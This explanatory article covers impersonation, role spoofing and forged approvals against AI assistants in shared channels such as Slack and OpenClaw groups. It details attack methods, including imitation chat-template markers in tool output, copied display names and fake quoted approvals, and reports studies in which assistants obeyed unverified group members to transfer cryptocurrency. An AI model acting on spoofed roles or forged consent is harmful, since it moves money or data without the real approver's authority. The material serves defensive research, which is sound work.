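# Impersonation and forged approvals by AI assistants in shared messaging channels

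## How an assistant reads and posts in a shared channel

A shared channel is a conversation that several people, and often several programs, can read and post in. An AI assistant in a shared channel is a language model connected to a messaging service such as Slack, Discord, Microsoft Teams or Telegram. It reads what people write there, posts replies and usually calls tools, which are programs that search files, send email or move money. Companies put assistants in these channels because people already work there. Colleagues ask for summaries, suppliers send documents and managers approve purchases.

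Most of these assistants started out as tools for one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed around a single user but came to involve other people. The field is young, and 53 of the studies date from 2025 or 2026. Recurring faults included mixing up speakers and putting instructions from people with less authority ahead of instructions from people with more. An attacker can cause such faults deliberately by planting text in a channel or in a document the assistant reads. The assistant may then mistake one person for another, speak in someone's name, or act on an approval that nobody gave.

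A company might have a payments channel on Slack where Ana is the approver, the person entitled to permit transfers, and Ben may only request them. The assistant can read the channel, open invoices and send money through a payment tool, and it is instructed to pay only what Ana has approved. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, includes the same situation, in which a participant asks for an action that someone else controls. The assistant should do exactly what the person in control has approved, decline if she has refused, and ask her if she is still undecided. By that standard, if Ana has said nothing, the assistant should ask her, however sure Ben sounds.

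### From Ben's post to the payment

Suppose Ben posts an invoice, mentions the assistant and asks it to pay. Slack sends a notice of the post, called an event, to the gateway, which is the software that turns messages into the model's input and the model's output into posts and actions. According to Slack's *The Events API*, the developer's server receives the event as structured data, acknowledges it, decides what to do and does it, for example by calling Slack's function for posting a message.

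The event identifies Ben by an account identifier, a fixed code for his account on the service. In a sample event from Slack, the sender is "U123ABC456". The channel also has a code, and the rest of the event is mainly text and timestamps. It doesn't include a display name, the name that people see beside a message. In Slack's *app_mention event*, the mention of the bot inside the text is a code too. Messages posted by programs carry a bot identifier, but Slack's *bot message* notes that some events also contain a username that overrides the bot's default one, so the same program can appear under different names.

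The gateway then checks whether to respond. OpenClaw's *Groups* describes this process for OpenClaw, a gateway that connects models to Slack, Telegram, WhatsApp and other services. The software checks whether the operator accepts group messages, whether the group is on the allowlist (a list of permitted accounts or channels), and whether the message mentions the assistant. If only the mention is missing, OpenClaw stores the message as context for later. By default, its allowlists mainly control who can trigger the assistant, not whose messages the model reads. When Ana mentions the assistant, the model's context can therefore include a remark Ben made an hour earlier.

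Next, the gateway builds the model's input. Besides Ben's message, this may include the operator's standing instructions, earlier posts and the invoice. Slack's *Context management* advises developers to search the workspace for relevant messages and files, and to summarize older material in a short record of the goal, constraints, decisions and outputs. The sample record has a field for links to cited messages but none for the person who made a decision. Unless the developer adds one, Ana's approval and Ben's claim that Ana approves could appear in the record as the same line.

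Each piece of input also has a role, a label that marks text as coming from the system (the operator's rules), the user, the assistant or a tool. The sample code in Slack's *Using the Assistant class* fetches up to ten messages from a thread, gives a message the role "user" if it has no bot identifier and "assistant" if it has one, and passes on only the role and the text. Slack wrote the sample for a thread between the assistant and one person, where this loses little information. In the payments channel, the same code would label Ana's and Ben's messages "user" without distinguishing between them, and label an accounting program's posts as the assistant's own. By contrast, according to OpenClaw's *Messages*, the gateway puts a sender label in front of each group message, though that label is also only text in the input.

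Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a benchmark of attacks on assistants, give a compact formal account of what the model does with all this. At step $t$ the system holds a context

$$C_t = (C_{\text{sys-dev}},\; C_{\text{user}},\; C_{\text{agent},t},\; C_{\text{env},t}),$$

whose parts are the trusted rules, the authorised user's request, the assistant's own past messages and actions, and everything from outside, such as documents, web pages, tool results and group messages. A function $\Gamma$ turns the context into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes: $x_t = \Gamma(C_t)$. The model $\Pi$ then returns $u_t = \Pi(x_t)$, which is either a reply or a tool call. Before a tool runs, a gate $\mathcal{P}(C_t, u_t)$ allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The result of the tool joins the context and the cycle starts again.

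The model works from $x_t$ alone, so it cannot use anything that $\Gamma$ left out. The gate works from $C_t$, so it could look up Ben's account identifier even if the model never saw it, provided the gateway had kept it. Without added defences, the gate lets nearly everything through, and the payment goes out if the model requests it.

The model's reply goes back through the gateway, which may post it directly in the channel. In OpenClaw's default set-up for groups, the gateway instead keeps the model's final answer private and posts only what the model sends through a message tool, so posting in the channel is a tool call like any other.

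### Three forms of identity

By this point Ben exists in the system in three forms.

| Form | Who sets it | Who relies on it | Ben's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account identifier | The messaging service | The gateway | A fixed code |
| Display name | Usually the account holder | People in the channel, and the model if the gateway passes the name on | "Ben" |
| Role | The gateway | The model | "user" |

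A sender's display name and account identifier can point to different people. If Ben changes his display name to "Ana", people see "Ana", but the identifier is still Ben's. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester copied the name of an assistant's owner on Discord and opened a new private channel, and the assistant obeyed him as the owner.

Chen and colleagues point out that standard chat formats typically have a single "user" role for all human input, so the role cannot show whether Ana or Ben wrote a message. It does not separate colleagues from strangers either. OpenClaw puts history, quoted replies and forwarded messages under the user role, in blocks that it marks as untrusted. Zhao and colleagues treat group messages as outside material even when the software gives them a role that normally carries instructions. A message from Ben can therefore be untrusted in their threat model even though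 the model receives it as a user's command.

The account identifier is the most reliable of these forms because Ben cannot edit it. It doesn't establish who is using the account, though, and Ben may be sitting at Ana's unlocked laptop.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. The person conversing with the model can type it (direct injection), or it can arrive in material the model reads, such as a web page, an invoice or another person's message (indirect injection). Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form when most work assumed that the attacker was the user. They described attackers who plant text on a page that a search will retrieve, email it to a program that processes mail, or trick a user into pasting it. An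 attacker can also hide the text in an image, or plant a short instruction that fetches a longer one.

The weakness arises because a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, including the operator's rules, Ana's question, the small print of an invoice and the role labels themselves. A database, by contrast, can take a command and its values separately, so that a customer's name never runs as a command. Because instructions and data are both ordinary language, the ability that lets a model carry out a request also lets it carry out a request it finds in a document. Greshake and colleagues compared processing such text to executing arbitrary code. Developers train models to give some roles more weight than others, but this learned behavior can fail, for instance through role confusion, in which a model treats text as coming from a role other than the one on its label.

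In a shared channel, the distinction between direct and indirect injection is less clear. Ben messages the assistant himself, which looks direct, but for payments he is a third party to an arrangement between the assistant and Ana. Zhao and colleagues class such messages as indirect. They ran OpenClaw on a real server with test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and had an unverified group member mention the assistant and ask for something harmful, in some cases a cryptocurrency transfer, without impersonating anyone. These requests succeeded with all five models tested, while success rates across all kinds of attack, including those using email and documents, ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%. The group-chat test had only 15 cases per model, in one deployment of one gateway, so other set-ups may do better.

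### Whose account the assistant uses

An assistant may have its own account or act through a person's. On Slack, this depends on the token, the credential that the software presents with each request. *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) says that messages sent with a bot token appear under the app's name. With a user token, Slack treats the app's actions as if the person had performed them, so messages appear under that person's name and the app can reach the channels that the person can see. One app can hold and use both kinds of token. On WhatsApp, OpenClaw has no separate bot user, and its documentation says that it "lives" on its owner's own messaging accounts.

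An assistant that drafts Ana's replies or updates her status needs some of her permissions. But if it uses her user token to post in the payments channel that an invoice looks fine, the message appears to her colleagues to come from Ana. Slack's *Governance and trust* advises that people should be able to tell an agent from a human "at all times", because an agent that passes for a human breaks trust and complicates auditing. According to Slack's *Developing an agent*, the interface can also label an assistant as an agent. Ussery recommends user tokens only for features that need a specific person's name or access.

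### Where someone could pass for Ana

Ben, or an outsider whose invoice the assistant reads, has several openings along the path:

- **The account.** Ben posts from Ana's own account, and every check on the identifier succeeds.
- **The name.** Ben copies Ana's display name, and the assistant or a colleague goes by the name.
- **The model's input.** The gateway drops the sender, so that Ben's words and Ana's arrive as those of one user.
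- **The message text.** Ben includes what looks like a quotation or a forwarded message from Ana.
- **The invoice.** The outsider writes into the document that Ana has already agreed, or makes part of it look like a message from a user.
- **The summary.** The gateway condenses a claim about Ana's wishes into a decision, and the source drops away.
- **The assistant's own post.** The assistant writes through Ana's account, and a person or another program takes the post for hers.
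- **An old approval.** Someone presents Ana's genuine consent to one payment as consent to another. This is replay, the reuse of a real message or approval at another time or for another action.

Three failures can follow, and each can occur without the others. The assistant may misjudge who wrote a message. For example, it may mistake Ben for Ana and tell him the balance of an account that only she may see. Other people may misjudge who the assistant speaks for. If it comments on an invoice through Ana's account, the bookkeeper may see her name and pay the invoice by hand. Finally, the assistant may accept a forged approval, meaning anything that passes for an approver's consent though the approver did not give it. This can happen even when the assistant knows exactly who wrote what. For example, Ana may write "yes" to a transfer of 400 euros, and the assistant may apply her answer to one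 of 4,000.

Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. Clear speaker labels would help the assistant tell Ben from Ana, but would not help with the "yes" to 400 euros. Giving the assistant its own account would prevent the bookkeeper's mistake, but Ben could still copy Ana's name. Forged approvals may also be the hardest to notice afterwards. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which an invalid approval got as far as a booking, and they warn that a task can hide one even when it seems to have gone well. Slack recommends an approval gate before an agent creates, sends or deletes anything. Such a gate protects the money in the payments channel only if it can distinguish Ana's consent from text that resembles it, and her consent to this transfer from her consent to the last one.

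## How a model judges who wrote a piece of text

An invoice in the payments channel can contain a sentence that reads like a request from Ana. The gateway gives the text the tool role because it fetched the invoice as a document. Whether the assistant pays depends partly on whether the model judges who wrote the sentence from the role label or from how the sentence reads. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models often rely on how it reads.

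### Chat templates and special tokens

A chat template is the formatting rules that turn a conversation into the single sequence of tokens a model reads. Each message becomes an opening marker, the name of the role, the content and a closing marker. If these markers were ordinary text, a supplier could type them into an invoice and make part of it look like a separate message. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, and notes that OpenAI had documented the risk by 2023.

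The usual solution is special tokens, which are units in the model's vocabulary that only the template should be able to produce. Someone who types the same characters gets several ordinary tokens, which look identical on screen but reach the model as different numbers. The true role of any passage is then the role name that follows the last genuine opening marker before it. Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, needs only two layers to apply this rule, and large models have many more.

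The protection also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because it can encode a typed marker either way. According to Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, common software for running open models passes a marker typed inside a tool result to the model as the genuine special token. To find out how much this helps an attacker, they planted the same characters in a tool's output under both encodings and compared how often the model called the attacker's tool:

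$$\Delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{special}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. The ordinary encoding makes the input slightly longer, so the researchers lengthened the other version by the same number of tokens. On three of four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, $\Delta$ was between 39 and 66 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B it was only 8 points, because the model still treated the ordinary characters as a message boundary when it reasoned before answering. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, $\Delta$ rose to 50 points.

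### The instruction hierarchy

Roles matter because they carry different amounts of authority. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. The system role outranks the user role, which outranks tool output. If Ana asks for a summary of an invoice that contains a request to transfer money, the model should write the summary and ignore the request.

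Models often break this ranking even when nobody disguises the source of an instruction. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models short, plainly conflicting instructions from the operator, the user, a tool and a saved note. For example, the instructions called for different ways to write the names in a data file. When models followed one of the competing instructions, they chose the user's over the tool's only about 53% to 79% of the time in most settings.

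When two conflicting lines shared one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of replies. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the models followed an operator's policy placed first less often when it was in the real system message than when the same words were in a labelled user message. This held in every setting, although the chat templates also put tool definitions in the system message, which may explain part of the effect. At most 2.9% of replies flagged a conflict or hedged, so Ana would seldom learn that the assistant had dropped her instruction.

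Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models system instructions that conflicted with user instructions. The share of replies that followed the system ranged from 10% to 96%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model at 10%, a simple classifier used the model's internal activity before it wrote anything to predict which instruction it would follow. The classifier was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for predictions based only on the kind of conflict and its wording. Edelman and colleagues cite this as a sign that models encode where instructions come from. This evidence is indirect because Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained the classifier on which instruction the model followed, and a model can follow the user without mistaking who wrote what.

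An attacker can also succeed when the model applies the hierarchy correctly. If the model mistakes a line in the invoice for a message from a user, it can give that line a user's authority and make the payment. This mistake is called role confusion, and an attack that causes it on purpose is called role spoofing.

### Measuring the role a model perceives

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace prompt injection to models misjudging who wrote a text. They argue that "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one", because models infer a text's source from its style and other cues that an attacker can control.

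To test the idea, Ye and colleagues needed to detect which role a model internally assigns to a passage. In ordinary conversations, a message's label and style go together. User messages, for example, look like questions or requests, so a detector trained on them could learn to recognise the style instead of the label. The researchers therefore placed each passage of ordinary web text, unchanged, under five different labels: system, user, the model's private reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words stayed the same, a detector could learn only how the label changed the model's internal activity.

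They call the detector a role probe. At each layer, the model represents a token $t$ as a list of numbers $h_t$, known as its hidden state. The probe is a linear classifier that turns this list into a probability for each role $r$:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}}$$

Training sets the weights $w_r$ and $b_r$. "Userness" is $P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$, the probability the probe assigns to the user role. A high value means the model represents the token much as it represents text under a user label. "Toolness" is the same measure for the tool role.

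The researchers first tested the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With correct labels, the probe rated the model's reasoning as 85% likely, on average, to be reasoning. This fell to 83% when they removed every label. When they put the entire conversation under the user label, it was 85%, and the Userness of the same text was only 2%. The probe had learned only from labels but responded to style, which suggests that the model represents the two in much the same way.

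They then put user messages from 200 real conversations under the tool label, where a command would appear if an outsider wrote it into a web page or an invoice. Userness stayed above 75% in all four models, though it would have fallen to almost nothing if the label decided the role.

| Model | Userness under the user label | Userness under the tool label | Toolness under the tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
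| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Position can also mislead a model about who wrote a text. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the very start of the input scored close to 100% for the system role, while a genuine system message that began 100 tokens later scored about 5%.

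#### From confusion to action

Ye and colleagues next tested whether Userness predicts what an assistant does. They asked an assistant running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page in which they had hidden a command to send out a file of credentials. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings. They attributed the text to the user in some framings, attributed it to a tool in others, and gave no source in the rest. They measured Userness only on the words of the command.

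Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, rising nearly steadily in between. Framings that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Simply stating who wrote the command was enough to change how the model represented it.

One objection is that these framings may simply be more persuasive, whatever role the model perceives. To check, the researchers fitted a model of the odds of success that included both Userness $U$ and the role that the framing claimed:

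$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,[\text{claims user}] - 0.64\,[\text{claims tool}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the framing makes that claim and 0 otherwise. Userness helps predict success even when the claimed role is held fixed, with an increase of 0.1 multiplying the estimated odds of success by about 1.8.

This still doesn't prove that the internal signal causes the assistant to act, because the researchers varied the text around the command and did not alter the signal directly. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did alter signals in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that a signal can predict the model's behavior well but have little effect on it. Altering the signal that best separated the two outcomes raised the share of replies that followed the system only from 13% to 16%, while altering a different signal raised it to 53%.

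All 1,000 attempts also used one fairly small model. Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work at the security company Operant AI, provide some support from other models in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* They adapted the role probes to two newer open-weight models and measured how strongly planted text registered as system text. They report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones. On a Gemma model, the figures were closer, at 0.80 and 0.76.

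Ye and colleagues also showed that text written to resemble models' own reasoning could lead several of them to act on it as if it were theirs.

### Content cues and structure cues

Edelman and colleagues agree that role confusion is common but find that style is only part of the explanation. They distinguish content cues (a message's style and meaning) from structure cues (the markers and role names around it). A short request looks like a user's message, and a block of formatted data looks like a tool's output. Genuine special tokens are a reliable structure cue, but a model may also treat ordinary text that resembles them as genuine.

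The "Who Said What" test separates the effect of a message's content from the effect of its markers. The researchers give a model a conversation, pick a few words that appear in it only once, and ask whether the message containing those words was a tool result. In one version, they join the contents of several real messages into a single message without any markers, so that a passage reads as if it came from a different role from its true one. In the other, they fill every message with random web text, so that content gives no clue, and add imitation markers.

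The models erred in different ways. Misleading content rarely fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the model failed on imitation markers. Misleading content fooled OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more often than imitation markers did. The results varied with the wording of the question, so they are stronger evidence that models use both kinds of cue than of how much any one model relies on each.

#### Tests with both cues

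An attacker can combine a request that sounds like a user's with imitation markers. Edelman and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks while exposed to planted instructions to do something else. For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs, each with one user task and one attacker task. In the control condition, the user openly asked for the attacker's task after the first task was done. In the injected condition, the same request appeared inside a tool's output, disguised as a new message from the user.

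| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when injected | Injected rate as a share of the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 30% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 45% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 22% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the injected requests, and about as few when the user made them. It seems to have refused because of what the requests were, and the disguise worked nearly every time the model would have complied with the user. (The figure above 100% is within the margin of error.) Such refusals offer little protection against a forged request for a routine transfer, which the model would readily make for a user.

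These rates are not comparable with ordinary AgentDojo scores. AgentDojo normally escapes tool output by writing it in YAML, a format for structured data. Escaping rewrites characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that planted text cannot break out of the field that contains it. The researchers removed that step and let the attacker insert any text except genuine special tokens.

They repeated the test with escaping on two models. With the usual YAML format, GPT-5.4 carried out injected requests 87% as often as requests from the user, while the attack failed against Claude Opus 5. With JSON, another common data format, and with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the rate was 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Claude Opus 5. Escaping therefore protected only Claude Opus 5, and only in YAML.

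Edelman and colleagues also built their own test, with 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. They drew the user's task and the attacker's from the same pool, which included sending an invoice total to an outside account. The attack succeeded in at least 98.5% of cases against five of the six models, and in 72.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The conversations were short and artificial, and no approval gate or similar check stood between the model and its tools. The results show how easily the models mistook a tool's output for a user's request, but not how often a company would lose money.

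### Why training against one cue leaves the other

Developers already train models on examples of prompt injection. Edelman and colleagues studied what such training changes by building a tiny two-layer model. They first trained it mostly on text without message boundaries, plus a little text with boundaries made of ordinary tokens, and then on conversations with special tokens. At that point the model identified roles by content, so imitation markers did not mislead it, but it mistook a tool message for a user message when the tool message used a user's typical words.

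The researchers next trained the model on examples of misleading content, each paired with the correct response. It learned to resist such content, but imitation markers now fooled it. Its attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, had shifted from the words of the message to the nearest role name after a marker, whether that marker was real or imitated.

A simplified form of the model in their proof shows how this can happen. The model computes a score $z$, and a positive score means "user" while a negative one means "tool":

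$$z = \sum_j \alpha_j \left[(1-w)\,C_j + w\,r_j\right]$$

For each earlier position $j$, $C_j$ measures how much the nearby words resemble a user's. The value of $r_j$ is $+1$ for the role name "user", $-1$ for "tool" and 0 for anything else. The weight $w$ sets how much role names count relative to content. The attention $\alpha_j$ is greater for a role name that follows a marker, and $\eta$ sets the degree to which an imitation marker is treated as real. A secure model has $w = 1$ and $\eta = 0$.

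Training on examples of misleading content pushes $w$ up, since content now leads to wrong answers, but it does not push $\eta$ down. The examples contain no imitation markers, so a model that relies on imitations and a model that ignores them produce the same output on every example. The proof shows that both solutions fit the training data, but it does not show that training must end at the insecure one.

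A full-sized model behaved similarly. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3.5-27B on the "Who Said What" test, one with misleading content and one with imitation markers, then measured how often each named the role correctly on attacks it had not seen in training.

| Version | Misleading content | Imitations of Qwen's own markers | Other imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
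| Trained on misleading content | 100% | 0% | 36.2% |
| Trained on imitation markers | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Each version became excellent at handling the kind of example it was trained on and improved little or not at all on anything else. Developers could train on both kinds of example, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist these particular attacks entirely. But they question whether more examples will teach a model the reliable rule or only a wider set of exceptions.

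### Defences and their limits

Escaping is the easiest defence to apply, and a gateway or the operator of an open model can do it without retraining anything. Besides escaping quotation marks, the operator can set the tokenizer to encode typed markers as ordinary text. Zhan and colleagues found that the standard setting covers only the tokens that a model's configuration lists as special. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, they found 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, the setting did not cover the markers around tool output. In three of the four model families they attacked, a determined attacker could also find ordinary tokens that the model treated much like the special ones. Even perfect escaping does not affect content cues, such as wording in an invoice that sounds like Ana, because they contain nothing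 to escape.

Some defences make the boundary of untrusted text more visible. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes spotlighting, which transforms outside text so that it cannot pass for an instruction, and a method that keeps changing the separators so that an attacker cannot predict them. Models respond to visible boundaries. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the competing one was in another language, but the average gain was only 3 percentage points.

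Training can reinforce the hierarchy itself. One method, SecAlign, trains a model to prefer answers that carry out the authorised task over answers that follow a planted instruction. Besides the poor transfer between cues, Ye and colleagues warn that a model that cannot tell who is speaking has to judge a request by whether it looks dangerous, so it may refuse Ana's requests as well as the attacker's.

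Other proposals change the model's design so that it no longer has to infer the role from a marker many tokens earlier. Role embeddings add a signal for the role to every token:

$$x_t = e_t + \rho_{\text{role}(t)}$$

Here $e_t$ is the usual list of numbers for the token and $\rho$ is a list shared by all text in a given role. Every word of an invoice would then carry the tool signal, including any imitation marker in it. A related design feeds each role into the model as a separate stream. According to Edelman and colleagues, the studies behind these designs report better resistance to prompt injection but did not test imitation special tokens. Both designs require the developer to change and retrain the model, which a company that rents one cannot do.

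#### Checking the perceived role against the known one

The software that runs a model always has a record of the role it assigned to each message. If it could also detect which role the model perceives, it could stop the assistant whenever the two differ. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a passage. This worked until the planted text included a line telling the model how to answer. The check then caught almost none of the attacks on Gemma 4 31B and only 25% of those on Qwen3.5-27B.

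Role probes worked better because they read the model's internal activity and don't depend on its answer. Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on artificial multi-message conversations made of random tokens, whereas Ye and colleagues had used single passages. The software flags a tool's output if the probe classifies any token in it as something other than tool output, so an attacker cannot hide a short command by surrounding it with harmless text. In tests on the same two models, the probes caught more than 99% of the attacks without a false alarm. They also caught every attack that told the model how to answer.

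Probes built more closely on the original design did worse, even after the researchers picked the best of more than a hundred versions. Gupta and Tembey's adaptation also did poorly, separating attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of only 0.71 on one model and 0.77 on the other. How well a probe works evidently depends heavily on how it is trained.

The strong results have limits. The researchers counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight tries. The harmless material included about 2,150 runs and conversations, so a false alarm that occurs once in several thousand might not have appeared. A harder test would use attacks designed to evade the probe. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which the developer of a closed model has but its customers do not. It detects only role spoofing, so it would miss a case where the model obeys instructions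 in an invoice while still treating them as tool output.

In a shared channel, the check is also limited by the roles that the gateway assigns. If the gateway places a forwarded invoice under the user role, as OpenClaw does with forwarded messages, the model and the software both treat the text as coming from a user, and the probe detects no problem. The same happens when Ben writes as if he were Ana, because both have the user role.

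## Several people in one prompt: how speaker labels are lost and kept

Ana and Ben share the user role because most model interfaces offer only one. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how developers train models. The examples that teach a model to follow instructions normally put every instruction under a single user role. A later stage, which tunes the model to people's preferences, usually scores each answer with one number, as if all users wanted the same thing. None of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested could give two people different roles.

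A gateway in a shared channel therefore has to put several people's messages into one role, a step known as serialization. It can label each message with its speaker or omit the labels, as Slack's sample code does. Yang and colleagues also describe a format with a separate role for each person, but they did not test it.

Suppose Ben asks for a payment of 400 euros and Ana agrees. The model's input could take three forms:

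| Form | Available roles | Ben's request | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | system, user, assistant | "Please pay the 400 euros", under "user" | "Yes, go ahead", under "user" |
| Serialized with labels | system, user, assistant | "Ben: Please pay the 400 euros", under "user" | "Ana: Yes, go ahead", under "user" |
| A role for each person | system, Ana, Ben, assistant | "Please pay the 400 euros", under "Ben" | "Yes, go ahead", under "Ana" |

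Without labels, the prompt shows that someone asked for a payment and someone agreed, but Ben could have written both messages. With labels, the prompt attributes the agreement to Ana, but her name is only more text in the same message. With separate roles, the chat template writes her name in a part of the input where senders cannot type, provided the tokenizer handles special tokens properly. None of the three forms identifies Ana as the approver, so the operator's instructions have to do that.

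Some notation helps to show the weakness of the labelled form. Let a conversation $M$ consist of messages with senders $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and texts $m_1, \dots, m_n$. The gateway writes a label $L(s_i)$ before each text and joins everything together:

$$S(M) = L(s_1)\,m_1\,L(s_2)\,m_2 \cdots L(s_n)\,m_n$$

If Ben can put anything in his text, he can include a line that looks exactly like Ana's label followed by an approval. His single message then produces the same $S(M)$ as two separate messages, one from him and one from Ana. Better training cannot fix this, because the model's input is identical in both cases.

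### Group messages under the owner's role

Zhao and colleagues, whose group-chat attacks on OpenClaw succeeded with every model, also compared group chat with other routes into the assistant. Their benchmark's 169 cases combine seven routes, 12 ways of presenting a request and five harmful goals: emailing out files about a cryptocurrency wallet, switching off the server's firewall, running an untrusted script, forwarding a summary of private email and transferring cryptocurrency. A language model judged each attempt, and the researchers checked for real effects such as sent emails and transaction records.

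| Route | Cases per model | Success rate across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack) | 15 | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% to 20% |
| File on the server | 50 | 0% to 50% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% to 20% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% to 100% |

Zhao and colleagues examined OpenClaw's code and found that it gave group messages the same role in the model's input, "user", as the owner's messages. Emails, files and web pages arrived under a separate role for tool results. The model therefore could not use the role to tell a stranger in the group from the owner. The attack worked even from an account that had never paired with OpenClaw and could not message it privately. OpenClaw enforced limits on owner-only tools separately, but the researchers conclude that such limits are not enough by themselves, because a stranger's message can still influence what the model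 decides to do.

They call the shared role one of the main causes of the difference between routes. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the code and did not rerun the attacks with group messages under another role. The routes also differed in other ways. In the group chats, the attacker asked openly, so the harmful request was the assistant's only task. In the email, file and tutorial cases, the owner had asked for something else, and the attacker's request was hidden in the material, for example as the last item on a checklist. A model may be more likely to reject a disguised request, or may keep to the owner's task. The repository attacks are also a poor comparison, because they worked through code that ran during installation and did not depend on the model accepting a request.

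The 15 group cases combine five goals with three services, and each was tried once per model. All used one OpenClaw version from March 2026, with a setting that let anyone in the group address the assistant. Zhao and colleagues did not compare messages with and without the sender label that OpenClaw's documentation describes. A cleaner experiment would send the same words under the user role with a true label, under the user role with no label, and under the tool role.

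### Whether models use the labels they get

A correct label helps only if the model acts on it. Yang and colleagues tested this on 26 models with Muses-Bench, a benchmark in which labels attribute each message to an invented employee. The employees range from interns to chief executives, and each has an authority level from 1 to 10.

One test involves conflicts of authority. Up to ten people give the assistant instructions, and the prompt tells the model to follow the person with more authority when two instructions conflict. For example, a chief executive may order a halt to a project while an engineer asks the assistant to continue it. In one version, the model lists the requests it accepts, and the researchers compare its set $A$ with the correct set $V$:

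$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}$$

A model that accepts the two correct requests and one wrong one scores $4/5$, or 80 on the benchmark's scale. In another version, the model must carry out the instructions, and a program checks whether the result meets requirements such as a word limit.

The access-control test is more like the payments channel. The model guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and its instructions list the people who may see it. In some runs, people who are not on the list falsely claim authorization, apply pressure or play a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized people the model gave nothing to. The utility score is the share of authorized people who received what they asked for.

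| Model | Choosing requests ($F_1$) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 95.9 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 |

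The best models usually chose the right person's request, but fewer could both serve authorized people and protect information from everyone else. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but failed to serve about two in five authorized people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all of them but failed to protect the information from more than a fifth of the others. Privacy also tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so an assistant that rejects Ben's first claim might accept a later one.

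#### Says, Colon and XML

Yang and colleagues wrote the speaker labels in three formats. "Says" attributes a message in ordinary words, "Colon" puts the name and a colon in front, and "XML" encloses the message in tags. In the access-control test, they tried each format under four conditions (no attack, false authorization, pressure and role-playing). Scores differed much more between models than between formats or kinds of attack.

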